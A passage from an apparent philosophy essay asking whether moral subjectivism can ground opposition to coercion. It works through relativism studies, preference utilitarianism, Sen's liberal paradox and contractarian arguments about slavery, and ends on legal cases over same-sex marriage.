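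The correlations also do not show what causes what. In some experiments, a stronger desire to punish a wrongdoer made people more likely to regard the wrong as objective. Encouraging people to argue to learn rather than to win made them less objectivist. So hostility may lead to objectivism rather than result from it. Wright and her colleagues think the influence runs in both directions. A third factor could also explain the link. People who are less open to new experiences tend to be more objectivist, and they might be less tolerant whatever they believed about morality.

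Another difficulty is that most of these studies measure how people feel about their opponents, not whether they coerce them. A Spanish conservative may dread having a left-wing son-in-law without wanting to ban the marriage, and a slaveholder could be friendly with abolitionists while keeping people enslaved. Evidence that relativists are warmer towards people they disagree with does not yet show that they use less force.

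Jesse Prinz has argued that if relativism makes people more tolerant, this counts in its favour even if it gives them no reason to be. A relativist can make this argument, as long as she remembers that it relies on her own liking for tolerance. She may also want to ask, as Stace did, *what* the new relativists would tolerate, and she cannot learn that from a single score for tolerance.

### Whether relativism makes people behave worse

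Critics worry more directly that people who stop believing in objective morality will stop behaving morally. Rai and Holyoak (2013), in *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior*, tested this with two experiments. In one, some participants read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation, some read an absolutist argument against it, and a control group read neither. All then had a chance to cheat in a raffle. Those who had read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat than either of the other groups. In the other experiment, people who read a relativist definition of morality said they were more willing to commit petty theft than people who read an absolutist one.

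The raffle experiment has a weakness as evidence about subjectivism because its two arguments differed in their conclusions as well as their theories. One group read that we should tolerate a practice that seriously injures girls, and the other read that we should not. Relativism may have made people less scrupulous, or they may have cheated because they had just read a defence of letting others do something terrible. Ana, a subjectivist who would ban the practice, could have written a third text that separated these explanations. The experiment with definitions avoids this problem, but it recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did.

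In *Moral Realism as Moral Motivation* (2013), Liane Young and A. J. Durwin found a similar effect on generosity. People they prompted to think of morality as objective were more likely to donate to charity. Pölzler and Wright are more cautious about such results than about the correlations with tolerance. They say it is unclear how well studies that try to shift people's views about objectivity replicate.

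Related research gives some reason for that caution. In a well-known 2008 experiment, people who had listed the Ten Commandments were less likely to cheat on a task afterwards. Nineteen laboratories repeated it with a total of 4,674 participants and could not reproduce the effect, as Medical Xpress' *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018) reports. The replication did not test Rai and Holyoak's claim, because listing commandments is not the same as reading about relativism. But both experiments relied on a brief exercise to change how honestly people behaved a few minutes later.

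Even if the effect were reliable, it would concern people who had only just encountered relativism. A student who reads half a page saying that morality depends on culture may take it to mean that anything goes, which is the inference Williams and Harrison attacked. Someone who has thought about the theory for years, and knows she can accept it and still oppose cheating as much as before, might behave quite differently.

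## Whether counting everyone's preferences yields a rule against coercion

Subjectivism does not by itself forbid coercion, but a subjectivist might hope to derive a rule against it by counting people's preferences. Hardly anyone likes being forced to do things, so the rules that satisfy the most preferences may be ones that leave people free.

Eric Reitan thought that many self-described relativists reason this way without noticing that they have stopped being relativists. In his 2012 blog post *Ethical Relativism vs Preference Utilitarianism*, he tried to make sense of Bernard, the commenter who defended relativism but also wrote about social progress. Reitan objected that if a society's values rest on its members' preferences, no change in its dominant preferences can be an improvement. Growing acceptance of same-sex relationships would be progress only for people who already valued them.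 He suggested that Bernard might really be a preference utilitarian, someone who thinks the right policy is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, with equally strong preferences counting equally. In Reitan's terms, one person's subjective preference then becomes an objective reason for everyone, although other people's preferences may outweigh it.

Bernard answered that he could talk about progress with anyone who shared his values, such as not wanting society to exclude minorities. He also denied that counting preferences would take anyone beyond taste. Once people agree on a goal, whether that is satisfying preferences or obeying a sacred text, they can measure acts against it objectively, but he saw no good reason, "beyond personal taste", for choosing one goal over another. He compared people who agree on a goal in this way to academics who devise a marking scheme for essays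 and then call it objective. Preference utilitarianism, he added, "isn't exactly to my taste", because its rules might clash with his intuitions.

Another commenter, Burk, accepted the label but couldn't see how the theory differed from relativism, since both ground morality in what people prefer. The two theories differ over whose preferences count. If Ana is a speaker subjectivist, only her own preferences count when she calls same-sex marriage right, but if she is a preference utilitarian, her wish is one among millions, and she may have to conclude that a law she hates is right.

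Ana can hold both subjectivism and utilitarianism, because subjectivism leaves open which acts are right. Reitan's contrast between the two obscures this. Sepielli notes in *More on Relativism* that one could turn utilitarianism into a theory of moral language by adding that "right" refers to maximising utility, but Ana need not add this. She can hold that her moral sentences express her attitudes, and that her strongest attitude is a wish for people to get what they want.

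### The added premise

The reasoning that Reitan attributed to people like Bernard goes roughly as follows:

1. What is good for a person depends on that person's preferences.
2. No one's preferences are objectively more important than anyone else's.
3. So everyone has a reason to help satisfy everyone's preferences, and to give equally strong ones equal weight.

Step 3 does not follow. Step 1 connects Ben's preferences with Ben's good and does not mention Ana. Under step 2, there is no objective ranking of preferences. As with Hitler's opinions, this does not mean that they all rank equally. A miser who cares about nobody else can accept both steps. To reach step 3, he would also have to accept that other people's preferences give *him* reasons.

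Reitan was right that this is an extra premise, but it does not have to be stance-independent. "I want people to get what they want, whoever they are; this law gives them more of it; so I am for this law" passes the test for smuggled standards. Bernard described his concern for others in much this way. He said that his reason for not treating people appallingly was that he didn't want to, and that he was happier in a world where happiness abounds. The premise becomes a smuggled standard only if the argument requires that the miser have a reason that depends on nobody's attitudes.

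R. M. Hare, who was not a realist, hoped to persuade the miser by appealing to the meaning of the word "ought" rather than to moral facts. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that anyone who says what ought to happen is prescribing it for every similar case, including cases in which he is in another person's position and has that person's preferences. If he imagines those cases fully, he will come to care about them as the other person does, and will have to weigh everyone's preferences as if they were his own. But Hare accepted that people can consistently make no moral judgements, so a slaveholder can escape the argument by asking only what he wants, not what he ought to do.

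The economist John Harsanyi faces a similar difficulty. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he imagines Peter, who could become either a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer might say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects. But Harsanyi thinks it would be inappropriate to call the choice wrong on the ground that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, if Peter has no desire to choose by that standard. He finds it hard to see how anyone could show by rational argument that Peter should have followed it. A slaveholder who has no desire to follow Harsanyi's utilitarian morality can say the same about it.

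### A town of a hundred people

Even people who accept the added premise may not be able to derive a rule against coercion from it. Suppose a town of a hundred people must either allow same-sex marriage or ban it and fine anyone who holds a same-sex wedding. Ten people want to marry, and each would gain 8 units of satisfaction if the town allowed it. The other ninety dislike the idea, and each would lose 1 unit.

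| Preferences in the count | The ten | The ninety | Total for permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | +80 | −90 | −10 |
| All except those that rest on a false belief held by forty of the ninety | +80 | −50 | +30 |
| Only those about one's own life | +80 | 0 | +80 |

If every preference counts, the town should ban the weddings, even though each of the ten people who want to marry cares eight times as much as any of their neighbours. If two more residents were gay, so that twelve wanted to marry and 88 objected, permission would total +8 and the same ban would be wrong.

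Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses a harsher example that Bernard Williams used against utilitarians. A prejudiced majority finds even the presence of a small minority disagreeable and proposes to remove it. Hare replied that such examples are unrealistic, since no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that the desire need not be intense, because enough Nazis with weak desires could together outweigh that suffering. If each victim loses *g* and each member of the majority gains *d*, the total favours persecution whenever the majority outnumbers the victims by more than *g*/*d* to one. In the town, that threshold is eight to one, and the majority outnumbers the minority by nine to one.

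Utilitarians have some better replies. Harsanyi would count only informed preferences, those people would have if they knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. If forty of the ninety mind only because they wrongly believe that children suffer, he would not count their dislike, and permission wins by 30. A subjectivist can consistently accept this correction if she cares about what people would want if they knew the facts.

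Reitan appealed to empathy. He thought that preferences against satisfying other people's important preferences often lower the total satisfaction a society can achieve, so society has a reason to encourage people to change them. The town example supports this, since permission would be worth 80 if the ninety stopped minding but nothing if the ten stopped wanting to marry. Dislike may also fade once the weddings begin. If the figures are yearly and the dislike halves after the first year, permission is worth +35 in the second. But Chang objects to making the case against persecution depend on whether prejudice will fade, since we would oppose persecution even if we knew the prejudice would last.

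All these sums put different people's feelings on one scale. Harsanyi suggests that we imagine being each person, with that person's circumstances and attitudes, and ask which position we would prefer. He expects different observers to usually reach similar answers. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, argues instead that comparisons of well-being need a non-subjective moral foundation. The worry is reasonable here, since Ana may think that a couple's exclusion from marriage should count for 20 and a neighbour's irritation for almost nothing, while Ben may think that 8 is too generous. If they choose the figures by their own sympathies, the total will partly reflect the views they started with.

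### Leaving out other people's business

The ban wins only because the ninety have preferences about other people's weddings. John Stuart Mill gave a reason for discounting such preferences in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone who is offended at his holding it, just as there is none between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it. Mill thought that a person's tastes are as much his own concern as his opinions or his purse. He applied this to a Muslim country that bans pork. Many people there may find eating pork truly disgusting, but he thought the public has no business interfering with personal tastes.

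The comparison with the purse assumes that we already know who owns what. Ben can say that marriage is a public institution in which he has a share, not a purse that belongs to the couple. American slaveholders described abolition as theft, so they could have used Mill's comparison too. Mill does not settle ownership by appealing to a natural right, because he says in the same book that he will not rely on any right independent of utility. He relies on people's long-term interests, which brings us back to the sums. Ana can say that she wants people to control their own lives and therefore gives little weight to a neighbour's disgust. Her answer relies on no hidden assumption, but it won't persuade Ben if he wants the public to control who marries.

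Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, gave the best-known argument for leaving out external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people do or get. According to Chang, he called including them a form of double counting. Utilitarianism is attractive because it gives each person's wishes equal weight. But if external preferences count, the ten can marry only if their neighbours respect or like them enough. They would depend on their neighbours' attitudes even if those attitudes were friendly. If thirty of the ninety each gained 1 from seeing the weddings, permission would total +50, and the ten would owe some of their security to popularity.

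H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that ignoring people's external preferences is *under*counting. In the town, the final count leaves out a preference held by each of the ninety. Chang agrees that "double counting" is a fair description only if we have already decided that these preferences should not count. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

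Yew-Kwang Ng uses the same idea more narrowly in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999). If a mother wants her daughter to do well but feels no happier when she does, counting both the mother's wish and the daughter's welfare counts that welfare more than once. If the daughter's success makes the mother happy, her happiness is a separate gain. By this reasoning, the ninety people's dislike still counts if the weddings make them unhappy.

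Dworkin's fuller argument is that utilitarians would be inconsistent if they counted a Nazi's wish for Jews to have less of what they want because of who they are. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences matter equally, so on his view they must reject the theory of justice behind that wish. Chang sees no strict contradiction, since someone can think a theory false and still count the wishes of people who believe it. But it would be odd for utilitarians to make some people worse off to satisfy a political view they reject and are trying to defeat.

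Dworkin says that utilitarianism must claim to be true. A subjectivist may not want to claim truth in his sense, but she can restate his point in terms of attitudes. She wants nobody's share to depend on what others think of them, and counting the Nazi's wish would frustrate that. The argument then has no hidden premise, but it won't convince Hart's objector, who may want everyone's views about society to count.

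The result also depends on which external preferences Dworkin's reasons exclude. Edwin Baker, whom Chang cites, would leave out only those that deny people's equal worth. Larry Alexander points out that someone can believe heterosexuality is the only proper form of sexuality without thinking that some people are worth less than others, though Alexander still considers the preference immoral. If Ben and the rest of the ninety think this way, the ban wins by 10 under Baker's rule, which counts their dislike, while permission wins by 80 under Dworkin's broader rule, which excludes it.

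Harsanyi's original rule was also narrow: he wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. The economist Sen had shown why someone might exclude them. In one of his examples, a poor person gains because the government taxes a rich person. In another, the poor person gains just as much by torturing the rich person, who loses just as much as before. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, the two outcomes are equally good. Harsanyi answered that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige him to help that person hurt another out of malice.

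Of these arguments, Harsanyi's fits subjectivism best because it starts from an attitude. It gives a motive to ignore malice, but only to people who feel goodwill towards everyone. But many of the ninety may bear the ten no malice. Some may believe that marriage between a man and a woman is good for everybody and be sorry to disappoint the ten. Harsanyi later went further, saying in a note to his 1992 paper that social utility should exclude all external preferences. The appeal to goodwill does not obviously justify this, since wishing a friend well is also an external preference.

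Ana's support for same-sex marriage is also an external preference if she has no wish to marry a woman herself, and so is her opposition to slavery. A count that leaves out all external preferences therefore leaves out almost everything that a subjectivist would call a moral attitude, including the wish to leave them out. This isn't self-defeating, because Ana's attitudes can explain why she counts as she does without being part of the count. Similarly, an official may count votes because she believes in democracy, without adding an extra vote for democracy.

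Ben may also be able to describe his preference as personal. Chang notes that if the "goods" a person can enjoy include living in a certain kind of society, any external preference becomes personal. Ben could say that he wants his own marriage to belong to an institution open only to couples of a man and a woman. Dworkin needs a narrower idea of what counts as happening to oneself, perhaps one limited to a person's own experiences. Chang would count moral preferences about one's own life. These would include Ben's wishes to have a traditional church wedding and not to attend anyone else's, but not his wish that the other wedding should not happen.

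Excluding external and antisocial preferences does much less to rule out slavery. A slaveholder may bear no malice and have no views on how others should live. He and his customers may just want cheap cotton, which is a personal preference. Suppose slavery makes an enslaved woman worse off by 60 units and a hundred other people better off by 1 unit each. The total favours slavery by 40, even though none of the preferences counted is external or antisocial. Hare, who had done forced labour as a prisoner of the Japanese, argued in *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979) that real slavery causes far more misery than it prevents, so a utilitarian can condemn it on the facts. He was surely right about the misery. But Ana condemns slavery without first working out the total, and she would still condemn it if the total favoured it.

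### Sen's theorem

People who distrust such totals might follow preferences only when everyone agrees. That looks safe for liberty, since nobody could use it to outvote a minority. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even this modest rule can conflict with a very small amount of personal freedom. He considered ways of turning individual rankings of the options into a social ranking that always has a best option, and set these conditions:

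- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works whatever rankings people have.
- **The weak Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, society ranks *x* above *y*.
- **Minimal liberalism:** at least two people each have at least one pair of options, such as pink or white walls in their own bedroom, over which their own preference decides the social ranking.

No method meets all of these conditions. In Sen's example, either Prude, Lewd or nobody reads a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more, according to a passage quoted in *Lewd and Prude* (2009).

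| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, so society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto principle society must rank "Prude" above "Lewd". The ranking is circular, so whichever option society chooses, it ranks another one higher.

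Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, though he saw the appeal of the idea that a community should not reject what all its members want. If we respect each man's choice about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, although both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd did not. Robert Nozick reached a similar result in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by treating rights as control over certain choices, not as part of a social ranking. Each person exercises his rights, and society ranks only the options that remain.

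Chang keeps the Pareto principle and lets people give up their rights by agreement. Prude can promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both get the outcome they prefer. Sen later objected that enforcing this agreement would be illiberal, because someone would have to check that Prude was reading and not just turning the pages.

A subjectivist can also drop the condition that the method must work for all preferences, and leave out external ones. If Prude cares only about his own reading and Lewd only about his, both are content for Lewd to have the book, and the circle disappears. But this doesn't show that external preferences *ought* to be left out. A subjectivist who leaves them out is choosing liberty over some of what people want, for reasons of her own.

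Allan Gibbard gave a version about marriage in 1974. Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for a willing judge. Edwin would rather stay single, but he would sooner marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Edwin has the right to stay single, and Angelina has the right to marry the judge if Edwin won't marry her. But both would rather marry each other than have Angelina marry the judge, so the ranking is circular again. The circle depends on Edwin's preference about whom Angelina marries if she doesn't marry him.

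Ben's objection to same-sex marriage normally creates no such circle. The couple want to marry and he wants them not to, so their preferences are not unanimous and the Pareto principle does not apply. If the wedding is the couple's own business, their wishes decide the matter, but minimal liberalism does not require a society to treat it that way. A society could meet Sen's condition by letting people choose the colour of their bedroom walls while fining them for marrying.

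If people can give up their rights, as in Chang's idea, much depends on who starts with the right. Suppose money can make up for gains and losses in the town. If the ten have a right to marry, the ninety could pay 0.95 each, giving each of the ten 8.55. Everyone would be slightly better off than with the weddings, and if the ten accepted, there would be no weddings and no coercion. Any of them could also refuse and marry. If the ninety start with a right to forbid the weddings, the ten would have to offer them at least 90 in total for something worth only 80, so the ban would stay. The preferences are the same in both cases, and the Pareto principle does not determine which group should have to pay.

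## Whether self-interested agreement can rule out slavery

In the town, the outcome of bargaining depended on who held the right at the start. Contractarians hope to derive the rights themselves from a bargain. They look for rules that each person would accept because they leave that person better off, and unlike preference utilitarians, they never let one person's gain make up for another's loss. Subjectivists have reason to like this approach because nobody has to settle whose tastes are better. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, cites Robert Sugden's point that people with no common ends can still cooperate for mutual benefit. Since almost nobody wants to be a slave, a rule against slavery looks easy to obtain.

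### Two farmers in a valley

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes some parts that contractarian theories share. Each has a no-agreement outcome, or baseline, which is what people get if they fail to make a deal. Cooperation has to produce more than the baseline, and some rule has to divide the gain.

Suppose a strong farmer and a weak one share a valley. The figures below show how many sacks of grain each has per month after spending on weapons, guards and repairs.

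| Outcome | Strong farmer | Weak farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| He enslaves her | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| They live apart in peace | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Free partnership, starting from fighting | 8.5 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Free partnership, starting from peace | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If fighting and slavery are the only possibilities, both farmers prefer slavery. But they could grow 12 sacks if she worked as a free partner. Suppose each then takes the baseline amount plus half of the gain:

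share = own baseline + ½ × (12 − sum of both baselines)

If they would otherwise fight, they would have 7 sacks in all, so the gain from a bargain is 5, and he gets 8.5 sacks while she gets 3.5. If they would otherwise live apart in peace, the gain is 4 and each gets 6. The land, the work and the rule for dividing are the same in both cases. He gets 2.5 more sacks from the first bargain only because he would otherwise be fighting her.

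Even that bargain is better for both of them than slavery, so self-interest might end slavery without any appeal to morality. Something like this happened in Spanish Cuba, where a custom called *coartación* let enslaved people agree a price for their freedom and pay it in instalments. But if a free partnership produced only 9 sacks, he would get 7 under the formula, and he would rather keep her enslaved and have 8. He would also keep her enslaved if he expected her to stop paying him once she was free.

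Under the formula, he also gains from cruelty. His share of the 12 sacks rises by half a sack for every sack he can take off what she would get from fighting. If he burns her store so that she would get nothing from fighting, he gets 9 sacks and she gets 3. John Rawls had such bargains in mind when he wrote of the principle "to each according to his threat advantage".

### Hobbes's captives and Harman's rowers

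Thomas Hobbes thought that agreements people make out of fear can be binding. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that life without government would be so dangerous that people had good reason to give a sovereign their rights to defend themselves and to judge their own disputes. He thought a conqueror gained the same authority over defeated people who promised to obey in return for their lives. Captives whom the victor keeps in chains have made no such promise, so Hobbes held that they owe him nothing and may kill him to escape. On this view, an African in the hold of a slave ship could rightly revolt, but would give up that right by promising to obey in return for being allowed to live.

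Harman thought morality comes from real bargaining, most of it unspoken. In *Justice and Moral Bargaining* he borrows Hume's example of two people rowing a boat, who keep adjusting to each other until they row at the same rate. He used bargaining to explain why most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Everybody gains from a rule against harm, but rich and strong people expect to give more help than they receive, so they hold out for a weaker duty to help.

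*Reply to Harman* (1980) objects that anyone who learns this will feel less committed to the distinction, since it arose only because the rich refused to give way. Harman answered that the objection assumes relativism is false. It doesn't have to, because a subjectivist who dislikes letting the strong write the rules can turn against a rule when she learns they wrote it.

In slave societies, slaveholders adjusted much less than the people they owned. Harman thinks, like Ana, that we can judge other societies by our own norms, so he does not conclude that these arrangements were just. The bargaining may explain how we came to have our norms, but a different balance of power could have produced norms that permit slavery.

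### Buchanan's slave contract

The economist James Buchanan (1975), in *The Limits of Liberty*, started from the violent baseline on purpose. He wrote that nobody would hand down rules for living together "from on high", and people have to begin from where they are. He also refused to assume that they begin as equals, because a theory of rights that needed equality would fail wherever people were unequal.

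In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan imagines two people on an island with no law. Each divides his effort between growing food, stealing the other's and guarding his own, until neither can do better by changing the mix. Buchanan calls this the natural equilibrium. Both would gain by spending less on theft and defence, so their first agreement is a kind of disarmament. They may still not agree that each can keep what he grows. If one of them lives better by stealing than he could by farming, he will respect the other's property only if the other first hands over enough goods to make it worth his while.

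Buchanan admits that if one person is strong enough to kill the other or seize nearly everything she produces, disarmament may resemble a "slave contract", in which the weak agree to work for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence. He called this a "somewhat tortuous" reading of slavery, but he wanted his theory to cover every case. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he says that the terms depend on differences between people that exist or "that are thought to exist", so a successful bluff might be enough to enslave someone.

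Buchanan said that slavery plainly violates elementary norms of fairness. But Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, argues that Buchanan's account of how institutions arise creates a problem when combined with his test for changing them. Buchanan thought a reform should have the consent of everyone whose rights it alters. If the slave contract gives the slaveholder rights, the slaveholder can veto abolition. Buchanan never drew this conclusion, and in practice he expected reformers to win consent by paying compensation.

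When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament voted £20 million for the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Meadowcroft allows that such a payment may be the least bad choice if it avoids a war. An abolitionist could regard the payment as a ransom, but in Buchanan's theory it buys out a right, and a slaveholder who holds out for more money is within his rights.

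### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher David Gauthier started from equally hard-headed assumptions but wanted a less brutal result. In a passage that Margaret Moore quotes from *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he says that morality can be generated "from the non-moral premises of rational choice". His bargainers know who they are and what they own, and take no interest in one another's welfare.

Gauthier divides the gains by comparing what people concede. Let *d* be a person's baseline, *m* the most that person could get without pushing anyone else below theirs, and *u* what the person actually gets. The relative concession is then

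(*m* − *u*) / (*m* − *d*)

and bargainers should choose the outcome that makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. Because these are fractions, nobody has to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. If the farmers start from fighting, he could get at most 11 and she could get at most 6. At 8.5 and 3.5, each concedes exactly half of the possible gain. The rule therefore agrees with the simpler formula, and it too would leave him with the profits of violence.

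To prevent this, Gauthier restricts the baseline. His "Lockean proviso" forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's, judged against how the other person would have fared without them. If each farmer could grow 4 sacks alone, fighting makes him 2 sacks better off and her 3 sacks worse off, so its outcome cannot be the baseline. From the peaceful baseline, she has no reason to accept slavery, which would give her 2 sacks when she could grow 4 alone.

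The proviso does not guarantee equal shares. Suppose he could grow 6 sacks alone, because he has better land, and she could grow only 1. The baseline is then the same as if they had fought, so they reach the same bargain, 8.5 sacks for him and 3.5 for her, although neither has hurt the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, unequal talents can bring domination back even after the proviso has removed the effects of past force.

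Gauthier later gave up the idea that morality is the solution to a bargaining problem. In 2013 he proposed instead that rational people cooperate so as to make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. Each person's gain is still measured from what they would have without the benefits of cooperation, so the baseline question remains.

### Whether self-interest supports the proviso

A self-interested slaveholder will ask why he should give up his advantage before the bargaining begins. Gauthier answers that people will not willingly keep a bargain that rests on force. People can usually gain by breaking an agreement that others keep, and he thought they could overcome this problem by becoming the sort of people who keep fair bargains with others who do the same. If you seize what I have made and then offer me a deal, he writes in a passage quoted in *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009),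 "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply". According to Torek (1994), Gauthier claims that complying with a bargain is rational only if its initial position was not coercive. He supports this by observing that slaves would walk away if their master took off the chains and dismissed the guards.

Buchanan replied in 1988 that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative. "If a slave cannot survive independently, can he be said to be coerced?" he asked. He applied this even to someone the master had captured, because an independent life was not feasible while the master was there. By that reasoning, a robber who says "your money or your life" coerces nobody, because walking on unharmed is not feasible while the robber is there. But Buchanan called the theft of a wallet in Central Park "genuine coercion", because victim, thief and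 bystanders all recognise whose wallet it is. An enslaved woman then counts as coerced only if the people around her already recognise that she belongs to herself.

Gauthier is right that the slave contract differs from an agreement people would keep willingly, but this doesn't show that the slaveholder has a self-interested reason to prefer the willing kind. The strong farmer keeps 8 sacks after paying the guards. An equal partnership would give him 6, which he can get by fighting. The weaker farmer could refuse every offer that starts from force, but that would leave her with 1 sack instead of 3.5, and he can refuse her offers too.

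Resistance can make slavery unprofitable. If keeping her enslaved used up more than 2 extra sacks a month, he would do better to free her. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in 1791. Two years later French commissioners abolished slavery there, largely because they needed the rebels' help against Spain and Britain. In the American South, however, slaveholders paid for overseers and patrols for generations and still made money.

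Several critics conclude that Gauthier put morality into his premises. Uzan-Milofsky argues that his "fully rational" agents pursue mutual advantage where ordinary self-interested agents would pursue their own, and that this amounts to giving every bargainer equal power. Michael Moehler makes a similar complaint about the disposition to keep fair bargains. Koons (1994) treats choosing a standard of fairness as a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, and uses this model to criticise Gauthier's baseline. If fairness works that way, a self-interested person wants the standard that others use, and slaveholders did not use the proviso.

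None of this gives Ana a reason to reject the proviso. She can say "I am against any deal that starts from force" and condemn the slave contract without relying on an unacknowledged standard. Gauthier needed more, because he wanted the slaveholder to accept the proviso whatever the slaveholder cared about. If self-interest gives the slaveholder no reason to accept it, Gauthier's argument depends on a moral premise that the slaveholder can reject.

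Meadowcroft faces the same difficulty when he tries to repair Buchanan's theory by adding a right of exit. He would test an institution by asking whether people would stay if they were free to leave. Slavery fails this test. He bases the right on Buchanan's picture of human beings as able to imagine better lives and wanting the freedom to pursue them. That picture shows that the enslaved woman wants to leave, but it gives the slaveholder no reason to let her unless he cares what she wants.

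The value of a right to leave also depends on the alternatives. Most of the people freed in the American South in 1865 received no land, and many went back to work for their former owners for a share of the crop. They were no longer slaves, and the difference was enormous, but the threat of hunger still limited their ability to leave, as guards once had.

### People with nothing to bargain with

The weak farmer at least has labour that the strong one wants. Someone who can neither contribute nor do damage is in a worse position, because cooperating with her produces no gain to divide. Contractarians therefore have trouble explaining why anyone owes anything to people with very severe disabilities, or to animals.

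They have tried several ways of including such people. Lawrence Becker points out that many disabled people can contribute if others make some adjustments, and he proposes insurance for those who cannot, since anyone might come to need it. But people who know they are healthy will not want to pay the same premiums as people who are already disabled. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that people who depend on carers contribute something by trusting them, because trust makes cooperation easier for everyone. This seems true of many families, but it is a weak basis for a right, since a carer who does not value the trust loses nothing by betraying it.

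Slavery raises a different problem, because enslaved people were useful to their owners. The *Contractarianism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that it is irrational to leave people out of the agreement if they could both benefit and reciprocate. That depends on whether those who exclude them can take the benefits anyway. Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people had in effect agreed among themselves to dominate everyone else. One clause of the United States Constitution of 1787 was a literal agreement of this sort. It made slaveholding more secure by requiring states to give up people who had escaped from slavery in another state, and those people had no say in it.

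Powerful people can also protect others because they care about them. In an example based on work by Andrew Cohen, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also promises not to harm his dog, Rosko. Rosko gains protection without bargaining. But that protection depends entirely on Bob's affection, so a stray that nobody loves would have none.

### Hume's reply from sympathy

David Hume saw this limit long before Gauthier. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them no justice, strictly speaking, since justice depends on mutual advantage, but "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently. In his view, our moral feelings do not all depend on a bargain, because through sympathy we share other people's pleasure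 and pain.

A modest amount of sympathy would change the strong farmer's choice. Suppose he values each sack that she gets as much as a fraction *s* of a sack of his own. He then prefers equal partnership to slavery if

6 + 6*s* > 8 + 2*s*

which is true whenever *s* is more than one half. He would still rather have the unequal partnership, at 8.5 and 3.5, unless he cared about her as much as about himself. Malice has the opposite effect. If *s* is below minus one third, because he enjoys having a slave who is worse off, he will choose slavery even over the free partnership that would make him richest. Gauthier and Rawls set such feelings aside as irrational because they make cooperation impossible, but a man who enjoys being a master may not regret the lost cooperation.

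Gauthier left out kind feelings as well, because people can exploit them. He warned that affection may lead people to put up with arrangements they would otherwise find too burdensome. Slaveholders relied on such affection. Many enslaved people who might have escaped stayed rather than leave their children behind.

Sympathy is also selective. Hume knew that people feel more for those close to them, but thought they correct for this in moral judgement by taking a more general point of view. He condemned the slavery of the ancient world, yet wrote in a footnote to another essay that he suspected black people were naturally inferior to white people. Forty years later, by the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson's estimate, some 300,000 people in Britain gave up sugar because slaves had grown it. They had nothing to gain from the people in the cane fields, most of whom they would never meet.

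## Same-sex marriage: whose preferences does the law impose?

A slaveholder clearly coerces the people he owns, but in the dispute over same-sex marriage, Ana and Ben disagree about who is coercing whom. Ana says a ban forces Ben's preferences on couples who have done nothing to him, while Ben says recognition forces hers on clerks, bakers and anyone else who has to treat those couples as married.

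### Prison, tax bills and wedding cakes

Criminal laws against gay sex are coercive by the plain definition of coercion. In 1986, Georgia could imprison people for up to twenty years for having oral or anal sex, even in their own bedrooms.

Refusing to recognise a marriage is harder to classify. When Jim Obergefell married John Arthur in 2013, in a plane on the tarmac near Baltimore, nobody in their home state of Ohio tried to stop them or separate them afterwards. But Arthur was dying, and under Ohio law his death certificate would describe him as unmarried. Their case reached the Supreme Court as *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the states had not imprisoned or restrained any of the couples, and had only declined to grant them certain benefits. He thought liberty meant freedom from government action and did not entitle anyone to such benefits.

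Ana can answer that marriage laws can coerce people as well as give them benefits. Edith Windsor and Thea Spyer, a New York couple, married in Canada in 2007. When Spyer died two years later, the federal government charged Windsor $363,053 in estate tax, which she would not have owed if her spouse had been a man. People who refuse to pay such a tax face penalties. Wisconsin went further by threatening residents with up to nine months in jail if they married elsewhere to get round its marriage laws.

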